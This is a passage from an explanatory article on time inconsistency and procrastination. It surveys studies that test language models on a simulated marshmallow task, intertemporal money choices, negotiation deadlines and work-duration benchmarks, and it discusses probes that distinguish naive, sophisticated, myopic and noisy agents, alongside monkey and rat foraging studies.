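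Much of the damage came from students overestimating their chance of finishing, a mistake that none of the toy agents make. Students with three lists put their chance of completing all of them at 83% to 90%, but only 30% to 38% completed the third. The software reported that a list contained an error without saying where, and many students gave up. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92% never attempted the second. Fewer than half of the students who began a list within a few hours of its deadline finished it, compared with at least 70% of those who began a week or more ahead. An early deadline left less time to find errors, so setting one could still hurt a student who correctly foresaw her delays but not her errors.

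## What do language models do in such tasks?

The test of language models that comes closest to the toy environments is a simulated version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which psychologists left a preschool child alone with one treat and promised a second if the child waited. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) turned a language model into an agent by describing its situation in text at each step and treating its reply as an action.

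An episode lasts 20 simulated minutes. Every minute, the prompt states how much time has passed, and the agent replies that it waits or that it eats the marshmallow. Eating gives a reward of 1 and ends the agent's episode, while waiting until the end gives 2. The agents play in groups of six, and the researchers varied four things:

- whether the agent could see what its peers had done;
- its age, which the prompt gave as child, adult or senior, or left out;
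- its appetite, which the prompt described as craving, liking or neutral, or left out;
- whether it had to question itself before answering or could choose to, up to a limit each minute.

All 19,200 episodes used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The agent ate at the first decision in 12.5% of them, ate later in 11.6% and waited until the end in 75.9%.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), by the same researchers, tests eight models over 84,540 episodes. It reports that 17.6% of the agents ate, but its count of 14,025 eaters is 16.6% of the total. Both papers report almost the same number of Gemini agents that ate, so the larger study probably includes the runs from the smaller one.

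The next table gives odds ratios for eating in any given minute. A value above 1 means the first condition made eating more likely than the second.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with visible peers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Must question itself, compared with may | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Child, compared with adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
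| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets, compared with craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |

### Personas, peers and a famous experiment

The personas had by far the largest effect. When the researchers removed both age and appetite from the prompt, almost every agent waited until the end, so agents that ate early were mostly behaving as a child or a sweet-toothed character might. Their stated reasons also fit the role. Among agents that ate, 54% of the children cited an impulse or craving, while 64% of the seniors weighed pros and cons. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that a persona may give the agent a different objective instead of revealing a trait of the model. An agent told to crave sweets has unusual preferences from the start, so it doesn't change its mind by eating early.

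Imitation explains much less. All six agents decide at the same time, so none has seen a peer eat when it makes its first choice, and the burst of early eating can't be imitation. Over the whole episode, 76.3% of the Gemini agents that were alone waited until the end, compared with 75.4% of those that could see their peers. Across the eight models, the researchers found no significant effect of seeing peers. Of the agents that could see their peers and ate, only 5% gave their peers as the reason.

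The researchers did not test whether the models were recalling the famous marshmallow experiment, which could strongly affect their choices. The prompt closely follows the experiment, with a room, a single marshmallow and a promise of two. A model may wait because it has read many texts that praise waiting, or eat when playing a child because it has read that many children did. Neither paper includes a version with an unfamiliar reward or neutral labels for the two actions, which would have helped to distinguish recall from a choice between one marshmallow now and two later.

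Forcing the agent to question itself did not help it wait. Among the Gemini agents, 74.1% of those that had to ask themselves questions reached the end, compared with 77.6% of those that could choose whether to. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation may draw the agent's attention to the temptation.

### Can the marshmallow reverse a plan?

The task also lacks the feature that made the naive agent go into the donut shop. On the shop map, the temptation was some distance away at first and became attractive as the agent approached. The single marshmallow is available immediately at every step, so it is always worth 1, and only the larger reward gets closer.

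At the start, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.04 values two marshmallows in 20 minutes at 2/1.8, or 1.11, so it waits. Ten minutes later it values them at 2/1.4, or 1.43, and has even more reason to wait. An agent with k = 0.1 values them at only 0.67 at the start and eats at once. Under hyperbolic discounting, exponential discounting or present bias, an agent that makes no errors either eats at the first decision or never eats. An agent that eats at the first decision is impatient, but it has not abandoned a plan to wait.

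The remaining agents waited for a while and then ate. In one published example, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with an adult persona and no special liking for sweets, waited 17 minutes and ate with three minutes left. An exponential discounter would eat at that point only if γ were below 0.79, but then it would have eaten at the start.

Random error can account for many of these cases. Of the Gemini agents that passed the first decision, about 13% ate later. A 0.75% chance of eating in each of the following 19 minutes would produce the same share, and the settings in these experiments left some randomness in the models' replies. But a constant error rate doesn't fit every model. For agents running on Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk of eating was higher early in the episode and after minute 14 than in between.

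Models that ate late also gave different reasons. Impulse or craving accounted for 43% of the explanations in the first minutes but only 16% in the last ones, where fatigue rose to 20%. Simulated minutes don't actually tire a program. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models probably reproduce the way people write about self-control, though they add that by a late turn there is also more waiting to write about. Neither explains why some models ate more often near the end.

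The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Several are small. The models differed widely. For example, the researchers classified 4,545 explanations from Gemini but only 15 from GPT-4o-mini. Newer models could therefore behave quite differently.

### Discount curves from questions about money

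Other researchers have skipped the episode and asked models to choose between sooner and later sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to such choices. A hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's answers. Larger models' answers tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better, and an exponential curve worse, than those of smaller models. The main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

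A model's answers can look hyperbolic on average even if each one discounts exponentially. Suppose a model discounts at 5% a year in half of its answers and at 10% in the other half. Averaged over many answers, its implied discount rate is 7.4% for the first year but 6.4% a year between years 10 and 30. The curve flattens as a hyperbolic one does, for the same reason that Fedus and colleagues could build hyperbolic values from exponential ones.

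There are signs that models answer such questions by calculating interest. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, what sum in one year and what sum in ten years would be as good as $100 today. If the answers are X and Y, present bias implies

100 = βδX
100 = βδ¹⁰Y

so δ is (X/Y)^(1/9) and β is 100/(δX). Each model answered 100 times, each time in a new session. Across the models, the median answers were $105 for one year and $259 for ten, which give a δ of about 0.905 and a β of about 1.05. A β above 1 is the opposite of present bias.

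But $100 grows to $259 after ten years at 10% interest, and to $105 after one year at 5%. If the models applied compound interest and picked a different rate for each question, β measures the difference between those rates rather than a preference for immediate rewards.

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report that several models had a δ above 1, as if they valued money more the later it arrived. Their formula can't give that result for the answers they list. Every model's answer was between $100 and $110 for payment after one year and between $150 and $310 for payment after ten, so δ must be below 1, although β can exceed 1.

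Some models may not have a stable discount rate to measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models lists of eight choices between sums of around 20 cents and asked at which question they would switch to the later payment. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random numbers.

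They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The discount factors they calculated could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini shifted by nearly that much. These two models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. As with the marshmallow, the prompt can determine how patient a model appears.

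A larger premium should make a model more willing to wait for the later payment, and a longer delay should make it less willing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the fitted choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. A discount curve fitted to such answers would describe very little.

Newer models may do better. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and worked out the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. For delays of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

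### A stated plan and a later choice

A model's answers could fit a hyperbolic curve perfectly even if the model would keep to its plans. The agents that count every delay from the start of an episode kept to theirs because they didn't reset their delays when the time to choose arrived. A model that answers one question about day 30 and another about today, in separate conversations, never has to reset its delays, so its answers can't show whether it would.

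A small change to the marshmallow task would provide a suitable test. The agent could have one marshmallow at minute 10 or two at minute 12. The researcher would ask which it plans to take at the start and again at minute 10, when only the time has changed. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the two options at 0.09 and 0.15 at the start, so it plans to wait. At minute 10 it values them at 1 and 0.67, so it takes the single marshmallow.

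None of the studies described above compares a model's stated plan with its later choice in the same episode. The questionnaires can't, because they contain no later choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) favors forced choices between dated rewards partly because they isolate preference from effort, attention and planning. That is reasonable for measuring impatience, but time inconsistency is a failure to carry out a plan, so a test of it can't leave planning out.

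The marshmallow studies came closer, since each agent made up to 20 choices in a row, but the researchers never asked for a plan at the start. For each agent that ate, Bogdanov and colleagues checked whether its last piece of reasoning before eating contained statements in favor of both waiting and eating. They found this contradiction in just over 1% of cases. An agent that resolved at minute 5 to hold out and decided at minute 17 to eat would not count, because each piece of reasoning is consistent by itself. The researchers logged the reasoning at every minute, so someone could still search the records for broken resolutions.

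The closest work on plans is *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which tests whether an agent keeps to the planning approach it chose for a task and whether that approach suits the task. It doesn't vary the timing of rewards. An agent could drop its declared approach because the approach was bad or because it lost track of it, without preferring sooner rewards.

No study found by early October 2026 runs a language model through the shop grid or the nine-day work-or-wait task. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* used a language model in a task with a deadline, but only to produce demonstrations of procrastination on request. This shows that a model can portray a procrastinator, which is unsurprising given how much people have written about procrastination.

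*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) places models in gridworlds described in text, the setup most similar to the shop grid. It estimates what a model believes about the map and how it values each action, partly from the model's reports and internal activity. Models often contained the information needed for a good move even when they moved badly. On the shop map, such a model might turn in at D2 without ever coming to prefer the donut, and an observer who saw only the path could mistake this for temptation.

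### Turns and seconds

A language model has no internal clock, and several studies have tested whether it can track the time remaining before a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation deducts time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents are told this rule.

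GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when the agents learned only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated how many seconds were left. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. An average message took about 37 seconds to speak, so five messages took roughly three minutes, and a deal within five turns should have been possible even under the shortest deadline.

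The agents had enough information to estimate the time themselves, and Sehgal and colleagues later told them to do so before each action. The results, as percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal, depended on the model:

| Model | Total time given once | Time left given at every turn | Told to keep track of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
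| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a reminder to act with urgency, without any number of seconds, worked even better than a countdown. Not knowing the time was therefore only part of the problem, since the model also failed to use the number of seconds to reach agreement faster. In the first round of experiments, the countdown had a statistically significant benefit for only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without it, perhaps because it negotiated badly under these rules, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off did equally well in both conditions.

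These agents missed deadlines, but nothing suggests that they procrastinated. An agent that loses track of time has a false belief about how long it has left, while its ranking of the outcomes may stay the same. If it agrees to an offer after reading that 30 seconds remain, it has responded to new information. The naive agent in the nine-day task, by contrast, knows which day it is and still puts the work off, so giving it a calendar would not change its behavior.

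If telling an agent the time removes a delay, the delay came at least partly from poor time tracking. If the delay persists, procrastination is one of several possible explanations. Most of the GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiations still failed when the agents had a countdown, but the agents could have been holding out for better terms, and they had not announced a plan to settle by a certain time.

### Working for a requested time

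More recent models have been much better at keeping time when they had access to a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on a task for a specified period and measured how long they worked. The 222 tasks ranged from exam questions to programming and research, and the requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent received each task three times, with a different requested duration each time.

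| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier than that | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Typical factor by which the time was off | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in working time for a request 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It usually overran the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest ones. The two OpenAI models ran in the same software, so the difference between them comes from the models. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software of Fable and Astra on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference between the two remained.

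The results for GPT-6 Astra also show why older findings on time-blindness may not carry over to current models. But the comparison with the negotiations is loose, because the negotiating agents had no clock and had to reach agreement with a partner, while Astra could look up the time and only had to decide when to stop.

An agent that stops at the right moment may not have worked until then. Among 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, 14 included a deliberate pause after the agent seemed to have finished. This is nearly the reverse of procrastination, in which the idle time comes first and the work is late. The agents' forecasts also mostly overestimated how long a task would take, an error that would tend to make an agent start too early if it had to choose a starting time.

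### Thinking past the deadline

Language models can also be late because thinking takes time. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long each model normally took to answer reasoning questions, then allowed it 75% of that time. The models could call a timer to see how much time had passed. For two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, the table gives the percentage of answers that arrived in time and the percentage for which the model checked the timer at least once.

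| Model | AIME: in time | AIME: checked timer | MATH: in time | MATH: checked timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 40 | 34 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 53.3 | 48 | 66 |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3 | 100 | 56 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 rarely checked the timer on the MATH problems and was late on about two thirds of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 always checked it, but on the harder AIME problems it was late as often as GPT-5.1. Checking the timer evidently isn't enough if the model can't shorten its reasoning to finish on time.

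Ma and colleagues trained TimelyLM-8B to respect time limits. In training, a late answer received no reward, and a correct answer on time received a bonus that grew with the share of the time budget it had used. The bonus was proportional to sin(πx/2), where x is that share, so it reached 71% of its maximum at half the budget and 99% at nine tenths. Because this training rewards finishing close to the deadline, an observer who knew only the model's finishing times could mistake it for a procrastinator.

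Some environments keep changing while the model thinks. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three small games that advance one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens (short pieces of text). When this allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the average score of agents that reasoned at length before acting dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These agents, which used DeepSeek models, often carried out plans that had become outdated while they were thinking. In the game Snake, one agent crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was thinking.

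If an agent in these games doesn't answer in time, the program takes a default action for it, which in one game is to stand still. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes the same effect with Claude Haiku 5.5. In one example, the model's slower mode finds a better answer than its fast mode but misses the short deadline, so the program carries out a fallback and the recorded action doesn't reflect what the model chose. If someone ran the nine-day task in real time and counted silence as waiting, a model that was still working out what to do on day 1 would appear to have put the job off.

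## What can such a test establish, and what can it not?

Researchers use toy environments in two ways. Some program the agent themselves, so they know how it discounts and what it expects, and they use the environment to see what behavior those assumptions produce. Others test an agent they didn't build, such as a person, an animal or a language model. They observe only its behavior and have to infer the cause.

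If a programmed agent follows its formula, results about it are as certain as the arithmetic. With k = 2, for example, calculation alone shows that the naive agent does the nine-day task on the last day. However, the search program that procrastinated at κ = 1.8 may not have followed its formula. A single example can also refute a general claim. On one of the graphs described earlier, the sophisticated agent incurs a cost of 21.8 and the naive agent only 11.9, so foresight doesn't always help. But a calculation can't show that any person or language model discounts the way these agents do.

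An unknown agent may delay for many reasons, so a researcher needs probes that different agents respond to differently.

### Six agents and five probes

In the table, each agent chooses between a small reward and a larger one that comes slightly later. The misinformed agent has false or vague beliefs about the task. The rationally waiting agent has consistent preferences and waits because a better opportunity may come.

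| Agent | State a plan, choose later | Add the same delay to both options | Offer a costly commitment | Lengthen the look-ahead or explain the task | Repeat the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Breaks the plan for the sooner reward | Can switch to the later reward | Pays nothing | No change | Breaks the plan again |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the plan | Can switch to the later reward | May pay | No change | Same behavior |
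| Myopic | Can break the plan | Can switch to the sooner reward | Pays nothing | Stops breaking the plan | Breaks the plan again |
| Noisy | Sometimes changes, in both directions | May choose more randomly | May pay | Little change | Varies by chance |
| Misinformed | Changes the plan on learning more | Can switch either way | Usually pays nothing | Stops changing the plan | Stops, if it remembers |
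| Rationally waiting | Keeps a plan that allows for news | Usually no switch | Pays nothing | No change | Varies with the news |

### Asking for a plan

The naive agent with k = 1 plans to wait for $110 on day 31 and then takes $100 on day 30. The sophisticated agent foresees this switch. If it can't prevent the switch, it says in advance that it will take the $100, and then does. A researcher should therefore ask both what the agent will do and what it would like to do, because of the two, only the sophisticated agent gives different answers.

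Noise, as well as bias, can make an agent depart from its plan. Suppose an agent picks the worse option 12% of the time, independently, when it states a plan and when it acts. Its plan and its action will then differ in about 21% of episodes. Half of these changes are toward the better option, so the agent picks that option 88% of the time at both stages, whereas a bias would make the percentage differ between them.

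Even a large shift can have a cause other than time inconsistency if the agent learns something between the two stages. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% chose it when the time came. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, construct a group with consistent preferences that behaves the same way. On any given day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full that the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. The 62% who know in advance how they will feel choose accordingly. The other 38% choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. As a result, about 50% of the group choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

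Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. Suppose the options lie on a single scale, such as hours of work, and the later self likes an option less the further it is from her favorite. An observer who knows the person's full earlier ranking can then rule out consistent preferences only if there is some pair of options whose ranking always reverses later. In another example, a person plans to split work equally between two dates but does 45% of it, on average, on the first. Depending on how the observer assumes effort costs change, he could infer a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17 from the same data.

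A strong argument for toy environments is that the designer can fix every payoff and tell the agent what they all are. No new information can then arrive, so if an agent that makes no errors reverses its choice even once, its ranking of the options must have changed. But the designer can't fix a person's hunger or remove all randomness from a language model's replies.

Strack and Taubinsky show that prices can help in such cases. Suppose a person would pay $1 of distant income in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, she would pay $5 for it with a probability of 0.2 and $1 to avoid it with a probability of 0.8. Her average price on the day is $0.20, so her preferences are inconsistent even though her choice doesn't always reverse. The same method can measure present bias. Someone who asks for $10 in advance to do a job tomorrow, but on average asks for $12.50 when tomorrow comes,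 has a β of 0.8. This works only if the value of the distant money stays the same and the person correctly expects how unpleasant the work will be. Someone who simply underestimates the work would ask for the same two prices.

An agent may also break its plan for reasons unrelated to timing. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* reports that people plan to stop taking risks after losses and continue after gains, but then tend to do the opposite. More people accept a risk if they can commit to their initial plan.

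### Adding the same delay

A researcher can look for a reversal without asking for a plan by offering two pairs of rewards at the same time. Columbia University's *Time Preferences* lecture slides describe thirsty people choosing between juice now and twice as much five minutes later. Of these people, 60% took the juice now, but only 30% chose the earlier juice when both options were delayed by another twenty minutes.

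A mixture of time-consistent people could also produce this pattern, which the slides describe as hard to explain by changing tastes. Suppose 60% of the group are very impatient exponential discounters, 40% are very patient ones, and all of them make softmax errors. When the juice is available now, nearly all the impatient people take it. When both options are delayed by twenty minutes, the impatient people value them so little that they choose almost at random, and about half pick the earlier juice. The patient people choose the larger amount in both cases. The share of the group choosing the earlier juice then falls from about 60% to 30%, although nobody's underlying ranking has reversed. To rule this out, a researcher has to test each person several times.

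This probe also doesn't require an agent to change its mind. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes static reversals, between two pairs of options, from dynamic ones, between an earlier and a later choice. An agent can show either without the other. For example, the agent with calendar weights can switch from the $100 to the $110 when both are thirty days later, but it never breaks a plan. An exponential discounter whose γ falls unexpectedly from 0.95 to 0.85 breaks its plan to wait for the $110, but at any one time it ranks both pairs the same way.

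The direction of a reversal can help identify a myopic agent. Suppose an agent that sees three minutes ahead can take one marshmallow at minute 10 or two at minute 12. At minute 7 it sees only the single marshmallow, so it plans to take it. At minute 9 it sees both options and decides to wait. The naive hyperbolic agent does the opposite, planning to wait and then taking the single marshmallow. The donut shop doesn't separate these agents as clearly, because the myopic agent there sees the pleasure before the regret.

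### Offering a commitment

A sophisticated agent pays for a commitment only if it changes the outcome. The student from the first section shows that the price doesn't measure the strength of the bias. On Friday, a sophisticated student would pay the following amounts to be bound to write on Saturday:

| β | Without commitment, writes on | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Saturday | 0 |
| 0.5 | Friday | 2 |
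| 0.4 | Sunday | 2 |
| 0.2 | Sunday | 1 |

The student with β = 0.7 is biased but needs no help. The student with β = 0.2 needs help, but she discounts its benefit so heavily that she would give up less to get it than the student with β = 0.5 would.

Agents that are not time-inconsistent may also give up reward for a commitment. If a noisy agent can predict that it will choose an option worth 2 over one worth 3 in 12% of cases, removing the worse option is worth 0.12 to it. It may also choose the commitment by mistake.

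A sophisticated agent will refuse a commitment that it can get around. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2023) shows that present-biased consumers may not want to lock their savings away, because they can keep overspending from the money that remains accessible as long as they don't reach their borrowing limit. On the shop map, closing D2 would be useless if there were another donut shop next door.

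A designer can test for foresight more directly by closing a shop that the agent never visits. With a limit of six moves, the sophisticated agent in the worked example goes to D1 because it knows it would stop at D2 on the way to the cafe. If D2 closes, it goes to the cafe. A naive agent that chose D1 must have preferred it to the cafe, since it believed it could reach either, so closing D2 would give it no reason to change its route.

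*Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) gives a general test for naivety that doesn't require the agent to state a plan. The test uses only which options the agent's first move keeps open and which it gives up. Suppose every option that the agent keeps open in problem A is one that it gives up in problem B. If the agent is naive, it must prefer what it planned to choose in B to what it planned to choose in A. If every option that it keeps open in B is also one that it gives up in A, it must have the opposite preference too. These preferences contradict each other, so no naive agent could make both first moves. The test assumes that the agent makes no errors, so a noisy agent could fail it by chance.

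### Seeing further and trying again

Lengthening a program's look-ahead distinguishes a myopic agent from a naive one. In the worked shop example, the undiscounted agent goes to D2 when its look-ahead is three steps and to D1 when it is four or five. At six steps, the look-ahead includes the cafe's second payoff, and the agent goes to the cafe. The naive agent already counts every payoff, so a longer look-ahead doesn't change its path.

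A researcher can't adjust a person's look-ahead in this way, but can explain the task better or list the total payoffs. If the reversals then stop, the agent had probably misunderstood the task. That conclusion is less certain for a language model, since the model may treat the explanation as a hint about which answer the researcher wants.

Repeating the task tests different things depending on what the agent remembers. If the researcher clears the agent's memory between episodes, any variation comes from chance or from the environment. If the agent remembers, it can learn about the task and about itself, so a misinformed agent and a naive one might both stop breaking plans. The researcher could tell them apart by offering a useful commitment afterward. An agent that has discovered its own bias may give up some reward for the commitment, but one that has only learned the payoffs has no reason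 to.

These probes still can't distinguish some types of agents. A sophisticated agent that has no useful commitment available behaves like a consistent agent with different preferences. An agent that responds to information the observer can't see looks noisy. An agent that dislikes resisting temptation may pay for commitment, as a present-biased agent does, and also has a reason to change its route when D2 closes.

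### Four measures of the same behavior

The next table applies four measures to agents in the task with a reward of 4.5. Each agent has nine useful days unless the table gives a different number. A plan counts as broken if the agent decides one day to work the next day and then doesn't. The lost payoff is relative to working on day 1.

| Agent | Broken plans | Days of delay | Payoff lost | Price for commitment |
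|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, k = 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Naive, k = 2 | 7 | 8 | 23% | 0 |
| Naive, k = 3 | 8 | Never works | 100% | 0 |
| Sophisticated, k = 2 | 0 | 1 | 3% | 0 |
| Sophisticated, k = 2, eight useful days | 0 | 0 | 0% | Up to 0.047 |

The agent in the first row is biased, but none of the measures detects the bias. The agent in the last row works immediately and loses nothing, yet it would give up some reward to be bound to work on day 2.

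Counting broken plans comes closest to the definition of time inconsistency, but it misses agents that foresee their bias. Asking for a plan can also influence the agent, since a language model may follow a plan it has written because the plan is now in its prompt. A researcher can avoid this by copying the episode, asking for the plan in one copy, and letting the other continue without the question.

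Days of delay are easy to record, but Heidhues and Strack proved that they can come from an agent with time-consistent preferences if the effort the work takes varies in ways the researcher can't see. This measure also leaves out agents that never finish, unless the researcher counts them separately.

The payoff an agent loses shows how much its behavior matters in that environment, but not how strong its bias is or whether it foresees the bias. In Maxted's model of lifetime spending, a sophisticated consumer with β = 0.5 spends exactly as much as a fully naive one with β = 0.5625, if both have a standard risk aversion of 2. With β = 0.75, present bias harms the sophisticated consumer as much as a permanent 2% tax on consumption would, and the naive one as much as a 2.4% tax. A bias of this size can do far more harm on a graph built to expose it.

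The amount an agent gives up for commitment can reveal foresight that the other three measures miss. Giving up nothing is much less informative, because the agent could be consistent, naive, or sophisticated but either not in need of the commitment or able to get around it.

### Poor foresight can look like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that is perfectly patient but can't judge distant rewards accurately. It forms a noisy impression of each reward and combines it with what such rewards are usually worth. If the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the average estimate of a reward u that lies t steps away is

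μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt)

where μ is the usual value and α is the variance of the noise per step divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. If μ is 0, this is hyperbolic discounting with k = α. With α = 1, the agent's average estimates of the $100 and the $110 match the hyperbolic values in the first section, so from a distance it usually prefers the $110. On day 30 it sees the $100 clearly and still underestimates the $110, so it usually takes the $100.

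It is reasonable to adjust a noisy estimate toward the typical value. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would do 4 units of harm, hitting a typical pothole does 1, and swerving does 2. If the noise in her estimate has nine times the variance of the harm from potholes, her estimate will average 1.3, so she drives on. She does so because she underestimates the harm, not because she gives in to temptation.

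This agent won't give up anything to commit itself, so the first three probes can't distinguish it from a naive hyperbolic discounter. Giving the agent better information can distinguish the two. Gabaix and Laibson predict that such an agent will act more patiently with experience, training or more time to think, and they cite experiments that support each prediction. A discount function alone doesn't predict these changes.

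Their formula suggests another test if μ, the usual reward, isn't 0. Suppose μ is 1 and α is 0.1. A reward of 0.5 is valued at 0.75 when it is ten steps away, so it becomes more attractive with distance. A loss of 1 is valued at 0 when it is ten steps away and as a gain beyond that. Hyperbolic discounting makes a small reward less attractive with distance and never turns a loss into a gain. A designer could therefore offer rewards above and below the usual value and see how distance affects each.

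The problem doesn't arise in a toy environment with a programmed agent that calculates exactly, because its estimates have no noise. For a person or a language model, showing every payoff on the screen reduces the problem but may not remove it, since the agent still has to compare them.

### Monkeys and rats in two kinds of task

An animal study gives a reason not to rely on one task. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task*, tested four rhesus monkeys on two tasks in the same sessions. In the choice task, each monkey chose between a small drink soon and a larger one later. Their choices implied that a drink lost half its value when delayed by 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

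In the foraging task, the monkey could stay at a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the one before. If it left, it got nothing for 4.8 to 12.8 seconds, and then the drink returned to full size. A monkey that discounts delayed rewards steeply should stay too long, because the benefit of leaving comes later. All four monkeys left much earlier than their discount rates predicted, and close to the point that maximized their intake. After the researchers removed extreme cases, three of the four still stayed slightly too long. Day-to-day changes in a monkey's discount rate didn't predict changes in how long it stayed.

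Blanchard and Hayden think monkeys misunderstand the choice task. The program adds a pause after an early reward, so every trial takes the same total time. If a monkey can have 97 microliters after one second or 175 after four, it should therefore take the larger drink. But if it ignores the pause, the small drink seems to provide 97 microliters a second and the large one only 44. Such a monkey belongs in the misinformed row of the probe table.

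Later evidence from rats complicates this conclusion. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, ran four foraging experiments with one group of eight rats and a fifth with another eight. In the first three, the rats stayed too long in every condition. In a fourth, the researchers moved three seconds of delay from after the reward to before it, without changing the total time. The rats then left about two harvests earlier, so the delay before a reward mattered to them even though their rate of intake hadn't changed.

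A model with separate weights for short-term and long-term rewards best fit the data from both the foraging and the choice tasks. For some rats, the discount curve from foraging predicted choices as well as a curve fitted directly to those choices. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies failed to connect the two tasks partly because they used one-parameter discount curves.

The two studies involve different species and few animals, so neither settles whether animals have one discount function for all tasks. But they show that an apparent discount rate depends on what the animal understands and on which model the researcher fits. Before calling an agent impatient, a researcher should check that it understands what happens after each reward. A quiz about the rules would be enough for a person or a language model, and a clear signal during the pause might be enough for an animal.

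### When the length of a step decides the result

A different problem can arise when a programmed agent has present bias, because the designer decides how long "now" lasts by choosing the length of a step.

The parcel that costs 4 to send shows that the length of a step can change the agent's behavior. With a waiting cost of 1 a day and b = 1.2, sending it immediately seems to cost 4.8 and waiting a day seems to cost 5.2, so the naive agent sends it on day 1. If each step lasts half a day and costs 0.5, waiting one step seems to cost 4.6, so the agent waits at every step until the deadline on day 10, although neither its bias nor the daily cost has changed.

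Sophisticated agents can respond even more strangely. *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot* (Laibson and Maxted, 2022) studies a consumer with an uncertain income and β = 0.5. With yearly steps, one extra penny can make this consumer cut a year's spending by about 40%. The present self saves more so that the next self reaches a level of wealth at which it will overspend less. With steps of about two weeks or less, these jumps largely disappear in the paper's main example, and the results closely match those of a continuous-time model. A stronger bias requires shorter steps.

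Short steps help only because random shocks to the consumer's wealth make it hard for one self to influence what the next self does. Laibson and Maxted construct a version without shocks in which the jumps remain no matter how short the steps are.

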